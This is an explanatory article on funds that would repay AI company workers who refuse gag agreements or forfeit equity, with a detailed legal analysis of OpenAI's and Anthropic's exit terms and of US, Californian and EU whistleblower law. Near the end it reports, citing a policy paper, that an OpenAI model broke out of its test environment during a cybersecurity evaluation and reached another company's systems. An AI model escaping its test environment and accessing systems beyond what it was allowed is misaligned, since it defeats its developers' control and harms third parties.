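# Funds that compensate AI workers who refuse gag agreements or lose equity

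## What workers lose by refusing a gag agreement, and the idea of repaying them

Companies that build advanced AI systems pay their staff partly in equity, a share of the company's value, which for many researchers is worth more than their salary. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been telling departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused, and a user of the online forum LessWrong proposed that donors repay him part of what he stood to lose. A fund like this would collect money from people who want AI workers to be able to criticise their employers, and use it to cover part of what workers lose by refusing.

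How large that cost is depends on what the worker would have signed and on what kind of equity the worker holds.

### The contracts

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract not to reveal specified confidential information. Technology companies routinely ask for one, often on the first day of work, and it normally leaves the signer free to discuss anything learned elsewhere. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise a company, even on the basis of public facts. *OpenAI*, a May 2024 roundup by the blogger Zvi, reproduced an example from Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who uncovered OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement: a former employee who told a friend that the company's latest published research paper was of low quality could be in breach, even though the remark revealed nothing secret. The term "gag agreement" covers non-disparagement agreements, and also any non-disclosure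 agreement broad enough to stop public criticism or to keep the agreement itself secret.

A general release is a more ordinary document, in which a departing worker gives up legal claims against the employer. Employers often offer severance pay in exchange, and some also ask for a non-disparagement promise. A worker who refuses goes without money that was never theirs. A forfeiture clause is worse for workers because they lose equity or pay if they fail to meet a condition, which can be signing a gag agreement.

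### Equity, vesting and tender offers

A company usually promises a new employee a block of equity that vests, meaning that the employee earns it in stages. A worker who resigns normally loses any equity that hasn't vested yet, but would ordinarily expect to keep the rest. Many vesting schedules begin with a waiting period in which nothing vests. OpenAI's lasted six months until December 2025, when the company reportedly told staff that it would end the rule (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*).

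In 2024 OpenAI's equity took the form of profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on a share of future profits. Holders were limited partners in a partnership, whereas employees of an ordinary start-up would hold shares or options in a corporation. Piper found that many OpenAI staff received more of their pay in PPUs than in salary. Zvi considered whether the partnership form might justify cancelling the units of people who left, on the theory that someone who quits the team gives up its profits. He thought OpenAI had already given up this argument, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the units "vested equity".

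OpenAI employees could not simply sell their PPUs, because the company was not listed on a stock exchange. Private companies get round this with organised sales called tender offers. As Calcalist described them in August 2026, these let employees and early investors sell some of their holdings to outside buyers, which in OpenAI's case have included the investment firms Thrive Capital and SoftBank. The company decides when to hold a tender offer and who may take part, and PPU holders had no other way to sell. One former employee, who later joined the AI evaluation organisation METR, recalled in a comment on the 2024 LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that chances to sell came only now and then. In between, OpenAI had not let this person donate the equity, place it in a charitable fund or give it to a colleague.

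A company that controls the only way to sell its units can therefore hurt a holder without cancelling them. Suppose a worker's units were worth $1 million at the last tender offer price. Cancellation would leave the worker with nothing, but a worker who keeps the units and is never again invited to sell has $1 million on paper that they cannot spend. The value of the units then depends on the chance of a profit distribution or a stock market listing. If the worker sees an even chance of a listing in five years at the same price, and discounts future money at 15 per cent a year, the holding is worth about $250,000 to them now. That figure falls towards zero if the worker also fears that the company will find a way to block a sale after the listing. Even without that fear, the holding is worth nothing to a worker who needs the money for rent or a lawyer this year.

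Fortune (2024) reported that, before the summer of 2024, OpenAI had made it harder for former employees to take part in its tender offers and had penalised those who had joined competitors. Piper reported that OpenAI could exclude people from these offers at its own discretion, and that former employees worried about this constantly.

Workers can lose money while they wait to sell their shares, even if nobody is punishing them. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a company, told Fortune that he held about $700,000 in shares which he could not legally sell until OpenAI had listed and a further "lockup" period had passed. Ho thought the share price could plausibly fall by half in the meantime, according to *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026). His case did not involve a gag agreement. A fund that promises to make up "lost equity" needs to specify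 whether it means equity that a company has taken away, equity that a company will not let its owner sell, or equity that has lost value while its owner waited.

### The exit papers at OpenAI

According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had been asking departing employees since at least 2017 to promise never to criticise it. The threat to equity came later. OpenAI was purely a non-profit in 2017, and some of its early staff had no equity to lose. One of them commented on the post that only the exit papers of people employed after 2019 put equity at stake.

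The pressure on those later employees came from two documents that they might see years apart. On joining, they signed grant papers with a short passage saying that if a departing worker did not sign "a general release of claims" within 60 days, the partnership would cancel the worker's units. This applied to vested units, because another clause already returned unvested ones to the company. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given the passage much thought. Even a careful reader might have taken it for the usual waiver of legal claims.

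The release that OpenAI gave departing employees waived claims, but it also contained a lifelong non-disparagement promise, a ban on soliciting, an arbitration clause (which sends disputes to a private tribunal instead of a court), and a duty to keep the agreement itself secret. Signers could not criticise OpenAI or explain why they were silent, so outsiders could easily conclude that they had no criticisms.

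Signing also carried a financial risk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* excerpts text that made a signer who broke the promises liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. The post warned that a single critical essay could in principle ruin its author. That may be too strong. One former employee who had signed commented that so strict a reading had seemed absurd at the time, and another commenter, Jacob Hilton, argued that the post had wrongly extended a clause about business relationships to cover any harm to the business. Piper wrote in her first report, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison, that a departing employee could lose all their vested equity by declining to sign, or by signing and later breaking the agreement.

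In two cases that Vox reviewed, workers also had only seven days to sign the exit documents, although the grant papers allowed 60. In that time, a person with most of their wealth at stake had to find a lawyer, understand a long contract and decide whether to sign.

Non-disclosure terms and severance pay in exchange for silence are routine in the industry, but threatening equity that somebody has already earned is rare. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called it "egregious and unusual" in remarks to Vox that Business Insider repeated. Piper found similar behaviour at one other major company, TikTok, and an old dispute over something comparable at Skype. Departing employees could not wait to find out whether a court would uphold the clause.

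### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's retreat

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, or how companies and states should control AI. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most tasks. He declined to sign the exit agreement. He said on LessWrong that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would say.

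TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) estimated that the equity at risk was worth about $2 million. Kokotajlo said that it was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and he confirmed to another forum user that this total included the equity. On TIME's figure, losing it would have cut the family's net worth from about $2.35 million on paper to roughly $350,000.

Kokotajlo seems to have been nearly alone in refusing to sign. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before him who had not signed. That is one anonymous recollection, and a few other former staff have since said they are under no such agreement, either because they refused or because OpenAI never offered it to them. On 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined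 to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and he invited any former employee worried about an old agreement to contact him. The absence of cancellations could mean that OpenAI would never have carried out the threat, or that the threat persuaded almost everybody to sign. It also leaves the designer of a fund with no record of how often such losses happen.

Piper published a second report, with leaked documents, on 22 May. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed the April 2023 papers that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity, and those papers contained passages giving the company sweeping powers over that equity. This was hard to reconcile with his statement that he had not known.

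The next day OpenAI gave way. It told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed (NBC Los Angeles 2024, carrying a CNBC report). It would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from their existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees. It also quoted an apology from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, for the distress caused to "great people who have worked hard for us".

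The memo did not address the second lever, access to tender offers. In late May a former employee asked the company whether it would ever exclude people from a tender or force former staff to sell their units at what it judged to be fair market value. In an email quoted by Newsio (2024), this person wrote that neither former nor current employees could feel safe from retaliation through their equity until the company answered. In June OpenAI told staff that current and former employees could from then on take part equally in its annual tender offers, as Fortune later reported.

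Even the release from the gag was hard to verify. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but at the time it had found only five who had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. It suspected that OpenAI had not emailed everyone. One of the five gave another explanation. OpenAI's email had lifted this person's duty not to criticise the company but not the duty not to mention the agreement, so announcing the release would itself have been a breach. This person asked OpenAI for permission and got it, but others may not have asked. The wording of the emails also varied. Some former staff were told that OpenAI was "releasing" them from particular clauses, and others that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. One pointed out that under the original contract, only a document signed by both sides could change the terms.

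Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still held his vested equity units. The loss that had made him well known never took place, though he had spent some weeks expecting it.

After refusing the exit papers, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, and TIME described him as bound by such agreements in September 2024. Refusing spared him any further duty. He could state his opinion of OpenAI, argue from public facts and say why he had left, but he could not publish what he had learned in confidence. In June 2024 he joined other current and former AI workers in an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the technology's dangers. Donors who pay for refusals of this kind can expect opinion and public argument, but not internal documents.

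### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, also used gag agreements, though with a different kind of pressure. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company and never to reveal the promise. Habryka cited private information and said he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

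Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, answered on the forum in July. McCandlish wrote that the company had by default put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements, and into some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never linked them to vested equity. It had come to see the practice as conflicting with its mission and had been removing the terms since the start of June. McCandlish added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone for raising safety concerns about the company. This promise is narrower than a full release because it does not cover criticism of other matters, such as Anthropic's politics or its treatment of staff.

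The losses a fund would cover at the two companies differ mainly in size and certainty. Workers who refused Anthropic's terms gave up a severance payment, a known amount of cash they would otherwise have received within weeks. Workers who refused OpenAI's terms risked losing an equity holding many times larger, but its value was uncertain, it might never have paid out, and the company might eventually decide not to take it. The severance payment is easier to cover, but the case for charity is less obvious because the worker loses a new offer and keeps everything already earned.

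### The proposal to repay Kokotajlo

The idea of repaying people who refuse was raised before most of these facts were public. In May 2024, before Piper's first report, the LessWrong user simeon_c wrote a short post saying that Kokotajlo had probably lost a good deal of money by not signing, and called his refusal "a public service". simeon_c asked whether AI safety funders could give him some money, or at least some recognition. Repaying all of it might be too much for them, simeon_c thought, but a partial payment would still reward the refusal and encourage future leavers to do the same. simeon_c offered to try to raise a substantial fraction. Kokotajlo replied with the 85 per cent estimate and added that his family was fine and nobody should worry about them.

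Much of the early discussion was about what he had lost. One commenter assumed it was either unvested equity, which people lose when they quit whether or not they sign anything, or the usual severance payment. That was a sensible guess for most companies but wrong for this one, and the comment was later corrected. Anyone running a fund will see the same confusion in applications and can resolve it by checking the equity grant documents.

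Another commenter asked whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak was worth more than the donations he could have made, supposing he would have given the money to good causes. The commenter left the question open but made a separate argument for the scheme. Later leavers may be less willing than Kokotajlo to bear the loss themselves, so if it would be valuable for some of them to stay free to speak, it makes sense to reduce what they lose. One reply said that refusing had clearly been worthwhile for someone like Kokotajlo, because signing a major AI company's gag agreement should disqualify a person from leadership in AI safety, and especially from policy work. A user named Buck objected to treating all the contracts alike. Buck had signed OpenAI non-disclosure agreements about three times, once for a month's work, once to attend an event and once to give a talk, and saw nothing wrong with that,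 but considered secret non-disparagement agreements the real problem.

The objection matters for eligibility. A fund that rewarded people for refusing every kind of confidentiality would pay them to reject terms that most employers reasonably ask for, and few of its beneficiaries could have worked at an AI company. However, the person who wrote that reply had met many people who felt unable to say anything about OpenAI because of non-disclosure agreements alone. Broad wording and legal doubt can silence people about as effectively as an explicit ban on criticism.

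Nobody in the thread reports raising or paying any money. One user asked Habryka to say if there was a way to donate, either to Kokotajlo or to a legal challenge that another commenter had suggested funding instead, and said a second person was also interested. Habryka promised to post if he learned of a clear opportunity. The exchange did not lead to a fund, and once OpenAI had confirmed that it would not cancel anything, there was no loss left to repay.

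The thread may have helped Kokotajlo more than a collection would have. simeon_c observed that the 85 per cent figure had spread widely on Twitter, and credited Piper's reporting with pushing OpenAI to give the units back. simeon_c also thought Piper had probably taken early hints from the thread, but had asked her to confirm this and had no confirmation. The claim that publicity moved OpenAI is well supported, since the company backed down within a week of the first report. If a donor had paid Kokotajlo $1 million in early May, he would have ended the month with both the donation and the equity. Before it pays anyone, a fund needs a rule for recipients who later get their equity back.

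### Leaving before anything has vested

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked there for four months. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left with no Anthropic equity because none vested until staff had stayed six months. The headline described him as having given up his equity to leave. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

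Coxon's loss had a different cause from the one Kokotajlo faced, though the headline makes the cases look alike. Kokotajlo stood to lose units he had already earned if he refused to sign. Coxon lost equity he had not yet earned, under a timetable that would have applied equally to someone leaving for a better-paid job. Mills mentioned no demand for silence, and signing a gag agreement would not ordinarily have made unvested equity vest.

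Should a fund pay in such a case? There is something to say for it. The loss was real, a matter of conscience brought it about, and it made the warning more believable: Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A cash grant would not spoil that, because its value would not move with Anthropic's share price. (The OpenAI equity is another matter, and anyone weighing his criticism of a competitor would want to know about it.)

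Paying for unvested equity is difficult in practice because the fund has to decide how much of it the worker would have earned, and there is no obvious cutoff. Coxon would have received the first portion after two more months, and perhaps the whole grant after several more years. The fund would also have to judge motives, since people leave AI companies every week for a mix of conscience, fatigue and better offers, and all of them give up unvested equity. A fund meant to defeat gag agreements can exclude unvested equity without inconsistency. But a fund meant to make resignation on principle affordable has to cover it, so it will need far more money and a test of principle that it can apply to strangers.

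A fund can help at different stages, whichever losses it covers. A legal-defence fund pays for lawyers and other legal costs so that a worker can contest the gag or the forfeiture. An indemnity pool promises in advance to cover specified losses, so a worker knows before refusing who will bear them. A fund can also pay afterwards, either through a replacement grant that makes up some or all of the lost equity or pay, or through a reward grant for refusing or speaking out, whatever the size of the loss.

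## Checking whether the gag and the forfeiture would hold up in court

A fund that repays lost equity has to find out whether the company can lawfully take it. If a court would make the company return the equity, the worker needs a lawyer more than a grant, but only money can make up the loss if the court would uphold the forfeiture. OpenAI dropped its forfeiture clause before any court ruled on it, so a lawyer has to reason from the wording of the documents and from cases about other kinds of promises, mostly not to work for a competitor.

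### What the grant required

The lawyer first checks whether the equity had vested. If it hadn't, the claim is weak. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker had taken part of their pay in restricted stock and resigned before it vested. The California Supreme Court let Citigroup keep the stock because the broker had not met the condition for earning it. California protects employees' pay more strongly than most states, so a worker who leaves before vesting would probably lose elsewhere too.

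Vested equity can still carry conditions, so the lawyer checks whether the original grant contained the promise that the company now demands. OpenAI's grant papers asked for "a general release of claims" within 60 days, and the lifelong gag appeared only in the exit document. The worker can argue that a general release, as ordinarily understood, covers only claims about past events between the two sides. A promise never to criticise the company waives no claim and restricts the signer for life. On this view, a worker who signs a plain waiver of claims has done everything the grant required, and the company has no ground for cancelling the equity.

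The phrase "general release" must have a limit, and its usual meaning provides one. If it covered any document the company gave that title, the company could have added a promise to hand back half the units or to work unpaid for a year, which no court would accept. Judges also tend to read unclear wording against the side that wrote it. Delaware's Supreme Court did so in *SI Management v. Wininger* (1998) with a partnership agreement that the investors had no part in drafting, and OpenAI's units were also partnership interests.

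The company's best reply relies on the rest of the paperwork. Equity plans often require a release "in a form acceptable to the company", and employers' standard releases commonly include confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The documents governing OpenAI's equity units also gave the company sweeping powers over them. The company would argue that a researcher with a seven-figure holding could have asked to see the release form before joining, and accepted the risk by not asking.

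This argument is reasonable if the grant mentions the company's own form, and a definition of "general release" that included non-disparagement would probably decide the matter for the company. Without such wording, the company has to persuade a tribunal that its discretion over the form of a document lets it add a lifelong obligation. Delaware and California both read a duty of good faith into every contract, which limits how a party may use such discretion.

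A worker can strengthen their position by signing a release limited to legal claims and delivering it within the 60 days. They will then have met the condition as they read it, and the company must defend its wider reading. If they send nothing back, the company can say they missed the deadline whatever the phrase means. The release should exclude any claim to the equity itself, or the worker will have signed that claim away.

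A promise to stay silent usually binds a worker only if the company gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Handing over units that the company already owes is not consideration for a new promise, which helps a worker who got nothing else for signing a gag. If the company allowed only a week to decide, the worker may also plead economic duress, meaning that a wrongful threat left them no reasonable alternative.

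Companies can easily fix this defect, though. Courts don't generally ask whether an exchange was fair, so a small severance payment or the company's own promise not to disparage the worker may be enough. A court would therefore be more likely to uphold the mutual agreements that OpenAI kept in force in 2024 than one-sided ones.

### Delaware law and California law

Whether a clause is enforceable can depend on the state. American start-ups commonly organise under Delaware law and choose it to govern their equity documents, while the leading AI companies employ much of their staff in California.

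Delaware's courts give great weight to freedom of contract. The state's leading case on forfeiture is *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), in which six former partners of a financial firm sued for money it had withheld after they joined competitors. The firm spread part of what it owed departing partners over four years and paid it only if they did not compete. The six lost between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million each. A lower court asked whether the condition was reasonable, as judges do with an outright ban on competing, and refused to enforce it. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that judges should keep sophisticated parties to such bargains except in cases of "unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances".

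Lawyers call this the employee choice doctrine, because the worker can still compete by giving up a known amount. The doctrine also defeats the argument that a forfeiture is a penalty out of proportion to any harm. Delaware's rule against penalties applies to sums payable for breaking a contract, whereas the state treats not competing as a condition the worker must meet before the money is due.

Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, extended the doctrine to much lower-paid employees. Rutledge managed a plant for a car-parts company on a salary of $109,000, resigned, and joined a competitor. The company demanded the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the stock had vested and Rutledge had sold it. A federal appeals court doubted that a rule made for wealthy partners should apply to him, and asked Delaware's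 judges whether it did. Seitz answered that the doctrine applied outside partnerships, even when a company demanded the return of benefits already received. The case then went back to the trial court, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Is an Employee Choice State*.

The doctrine assumes that the worker left voluntarily, so it may not apply to someone the company dismissed. Seitz also left open what should happen if a clawback is so long and so ruinous that an unsophisticated worker has no real choice. An AI researcher will have trouble claiming to be unsophisticated, but OpenAI's gag was for life, while LKQ's restriction lasted nine months after departure.

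California is much less willing to enforce such terms. Its statutes void most contracts that stop a person from pursuing a lawful profession, and in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965) its Supreme Court refused to let a company end a retired employee's pension for joining a competitor. Section 206.5 of the state's Labor Code also bars an employer from demanding that a worker release a claim to wages due until it has paid them, and voids any release obtained that way. If vested units are wages, the company could not make a worker sign even a plain waiver to keep them.

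Whether OpenAI's profit units are wages is unsettled. The court in *Schachter* analyzed restricted stock under the wage statutes, and many OpenAI staff earned more in units than in salary, which makes the units look like pay for work. However, a federal appeals court held in *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999) that stock options were not wages under California law, and that the wage statutes did not stop IBM from reclaiming a California employee's option profits. Unlike an option, a profit unit doesn't require the holder to buy anything, but it too has no fixed value until somebody buys it.

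A worker therefore has reason to contest whether California or Delaware law applies. Section 925 of California's Labor Code, in force since 2017, lets employees who mainly live and work in the state reject clauses that take away the protection of California law or send a California dispute elsewhere, if their employer imposed those clauses as a condition of the job. It doesn't help an employee whose own lawyer negotiated the clause, and the company may argue that equity was an investment, not a condition of employment. Delaware's judges do not always apply Delaware law. In *Focus Financial Partners v. Holsopple* (2020), the state's Court of Chancery applied California law to a California worker's unit agreements even though they named Delaware.

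The documents a worker signed also determine whether a court or an arbitrator decides the dispute. OpenAI's exit document contained an arbitration clause, which does not bind a worker who refused to sign it, but the equity grant or the first-day paperwork may contain another. Federal law requires courts to enforce most such clauses. An arbitrator hears the case in private, and the loser can rarely appeal over a legal mistake, so the result is harder to predict and sets no precedent for the next worker. Privacy also reduces the worker's leverage, given how quickly OpenAI retreated once its terms were public. A worker bound by an arbitration clause can still complain to a government agency, because the agency never agreed to the clause.

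### Whether rulings on competition carry over to speech

A company with a Delaware clause will argue that these rulings decide the matter, because if a worker can lose millions for taking a new job, they can also lose it for attacking their old employer. The United States Constitution restrains governments, not private employers, and American courts routinely enforce non-disparagement agreements. The Cantor Fitzgerald partnership agreement listed disparaging comments to the media among the acts that would make a former partner lose their remaining money. The Delaware Supreme Court described that term without criticism, but it had no reason to rule on it because the dispute was about competition.

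The comparison is weaker than it looks because Cantor's partners and LKQ's manager had signed documents that named the forbidden conduct and what they would forfeit for it, so they could weigh both when they chose to leave. The document OpenAI's staff had signed only mentioned a release. The employee choice doctrine enforces a choice the worker made, and it does little to help a company add a condition afterwards.

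A gag also restrains people more than a forfeiture does. Seitz relied on the fact that forfeiture-for-competition terms are not enforceable by injunction and do not deprive the public of the worker's services. OpenAI's staff had to choose between losing their units and accepting a binding lifelong promise, which a court could in principle enforce with damages or an order to stay silent. If they signed, the public would not hear what they had to say. This argument would be weaker against a clause that ended payments to anyone who criticised the company, without requiring a promise.

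Finally, legislators have already barred employers from suppressing certain statements. A statute may forbid a term that requires silence about a crime, in which case a judge doesn't have to weigh freedom of contract against a vague public interest. The rulings on competition probably apply to a forfeiture that names disparagement and doesn't penalize protected reports, but they apply poorly to OpenAI's old arrangement.

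### Rules that void or limit gags

The broadest federal rule on company secrets protects reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets. Since 2011, the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) has barred anyone from impeding reports to the agency about possible breaches of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers companies without publicly traded shares. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards.

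OpenAI employees used the rule in a complaint to the SEC in July 2024. They alleged that the company had imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made staff waive such awards, and required its consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) report in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that the complaint was still unresolved a year later. They also point out that it treated broken safety commitments as a way of misleading investors, so staff at a company that made no commitments would have nothing to report under securities law. The rule also leaves enforcement to the SEC, and a worker does not get equity back just because the agency takes up a complaint.

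The National Labor Relations Act protects a different kind of speech. It gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a hospital broke the law merely by offering 11 employees severance pay on condition that they kept the terms confidential and said nothing to harm its image. The ruling is therefore unusually useful to someone who refuses to sign, and they can benefit from it without having reported anything.

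In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the Board's order against the hospital in *McLaren Macomb* without endorsing all of the Board's reasoning. The decision was still Board precedent at the start of 2026, but by then the Board had a Republican majority, and its general counsel's office had withdrawn earlier guidance based on a broad reading of the decision. A lawyer should check for a later ruling before relying on the decision. The worker has only six months to file a charge.

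The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. At an AI company this can exclude a team leader with three junior researchers, and therefore many of the people who know the most. The Act is also poorly suited to protecting warnings about technology. In the *Jefferson Standard* case of 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes, because the leaflets did not mention their labour dispute. An engineer who says that understaffing makes the safety team's work impossible has a fair claim to protection, but one who says that a model could help terrorists may have none.

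California's SB 331, known as the Silenced No More Act, applies to agreements made since January 2022. It bars employment and separation agreements from using non-disparagement terms to stop workers from disclosing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. A separation agreement that limits what a worker may say about working conditions must state this exception explicitly. The employer must also give the worker at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met that requirement, but an exit agreement without the exception would have been unlawful, and a worker could hardly forfeit units for refusing to sign it. Companies can avoid the problem by adding the required sentence and leaving the rest of the gag unchanged.

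The federal Speak Out Act, in force since December 2022, makes non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable only in disputes over sexual harassment or assault, and only if the worker agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. It does not apply to warnings about AI.

Since 2016, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the United States Code has protected people from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A separate provision covers documents filed with a court under seal. The immunity does not cover social media posts or conversations with reporters. By its terms, it applies to liability under trade-secret law, so the company could still sue for breach of contract. Wilson and colleagues argue that workers may be able to avoid the issue,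 because a finding that a model is dangerous is not a trade secret, even though the method used to test the model may be.

Workers rarely know these rules. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that using government channels "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". Under several of the rules just described, that was probably wrong if the employee was reporting lawbreaking. A void clause still silences people who believe it is valid or cannot afford to test it in court. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* makes the same point.

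### Which safety reports the law protects from retaliation

Voiding a gag stops the company from suing, but not necessarily from firing the worker or punishing them in some other way. For protection against that, the worker needs a law against retaliation. The most important one for AI staff is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI calls the statute quite strong but notes that it does not cover a serious danger that breaks no law.

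California tried to narrow that gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of companies that train the largest models when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. The company may not make a contract that prevents such a report. An employee who wins in court can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to their treatment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

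SB 53's definitions exclude most of what a worried employee might see. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with biological weapons, a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI analysed an earlier draft, which set the human threshold at 100 people. It imagined a developer lying about test results for a model that gives excellent instructions for terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. An employee who reported this would probably have had no protection under the draft, and SB 53 as enacted also leaves conventional explosives off its list.

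SB 53 also covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator would qualify, but an engineer who happens to overhear something alarming may not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

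In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current and former workers, and contractors, who reasonably believed their report was true. They may report to the company or directly to an authority. They may also go public if an earlier report brought no adequate action within the set time, usually three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. No contract can waive these rights, and workers are not liable for breaking a duty of confidentiality if they reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This is the most generous regime for AI workers and the closest to protecting a warning in the press.

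A worker's report must still concern conduct that breaks the Act or defeats its purpose. National laws put the directive into effect, so a researcher employed in San Francisco would struggle to use a French or German statute to recover units from an American partnership, even if the model was on sale in Paris.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill the main gap in American law if Congress passed it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that it would protect workers who report a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also protect reports of weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's models, and would void any contract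 waiving its protections. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a worker who suffered retaliation could regain their job and receive double back pay. Legisletter still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026.

That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. To show why the protection is needed, the paper cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told an official.

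Another federal proposal could leave Californians worse off. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House released in 2026, would protect employees who report breaches of federal AI laws. For three years, it would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects the block to fall most heavily on laws such as SB 53. California could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not model development. If that argument failed, its workers would lose protection for warning of a catastrophe and be protected only for reporting lawbreaking.

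### What the rules leave uncovered

The table below sets out how these rules apply to a worker in California who has signed a broad gag.

| What the worker does | Can the gag stop it? | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the SEC that the company misled investors about safety | No | Yes, under federal securities law |
| Tells the attorney general about a catastrophic risk | No, if the worker has a safety role that SB 53 covers | Yes, for the same workers |
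| Joins colleagues in complaining publicly about working conditions | Probably not, unless the worker is a supervisor | Yes, with the same exception |
| Tells an official about a serious danger that breaks no law and falls below SB 53's threshold | Possibly; a court might refuse to enforce it on grounds of public policy | Little now; the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add it |
| Publishes a critical opinion based on public facts | Usually yes | Very little |

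The last row describes what OpenAI's gag was designed to prevent and what Kokotajlo wanted to stay free to do. American whistleblower laws protect insiders who take information to somebody in authority. An essay arguing that a company's published safety plan is inadequate contains no inside information and is addressed to the public, so these laws give it little protection. Even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, as Bullock and Arnold note.

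The Institute for Law & AI observes that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a competitor's model by hiring someone who had access to it. This is a reason to favour official channels where secrets are involved, but not to allow a ban on opinions about public facts, which reveal no secrets. Legislators have left contracts to govern those opinions.

California law offers workers a partial defense against gag agreements, which lawyers have barely tried on AI companies. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, and the California Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that these activities include campaigning for a cause. An employee who publicly supports a bill to regulate AI might qualify. The sections are much less certain to protect a former employee's equity, or criticism unrelated to a political question.

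Legal protection for warning about a danger that breaks no law depends heavily on where the worker is. New York and Illinois protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers warnings of danger to any person's health or safety and voids agreements that would prevent a protected disclosure. British law sets stricter conditions for going to the press, including that the worker must not act for personal gain. A British worker who is privately rewarded for speaking out could therefore lose protection they would otherwise have had.

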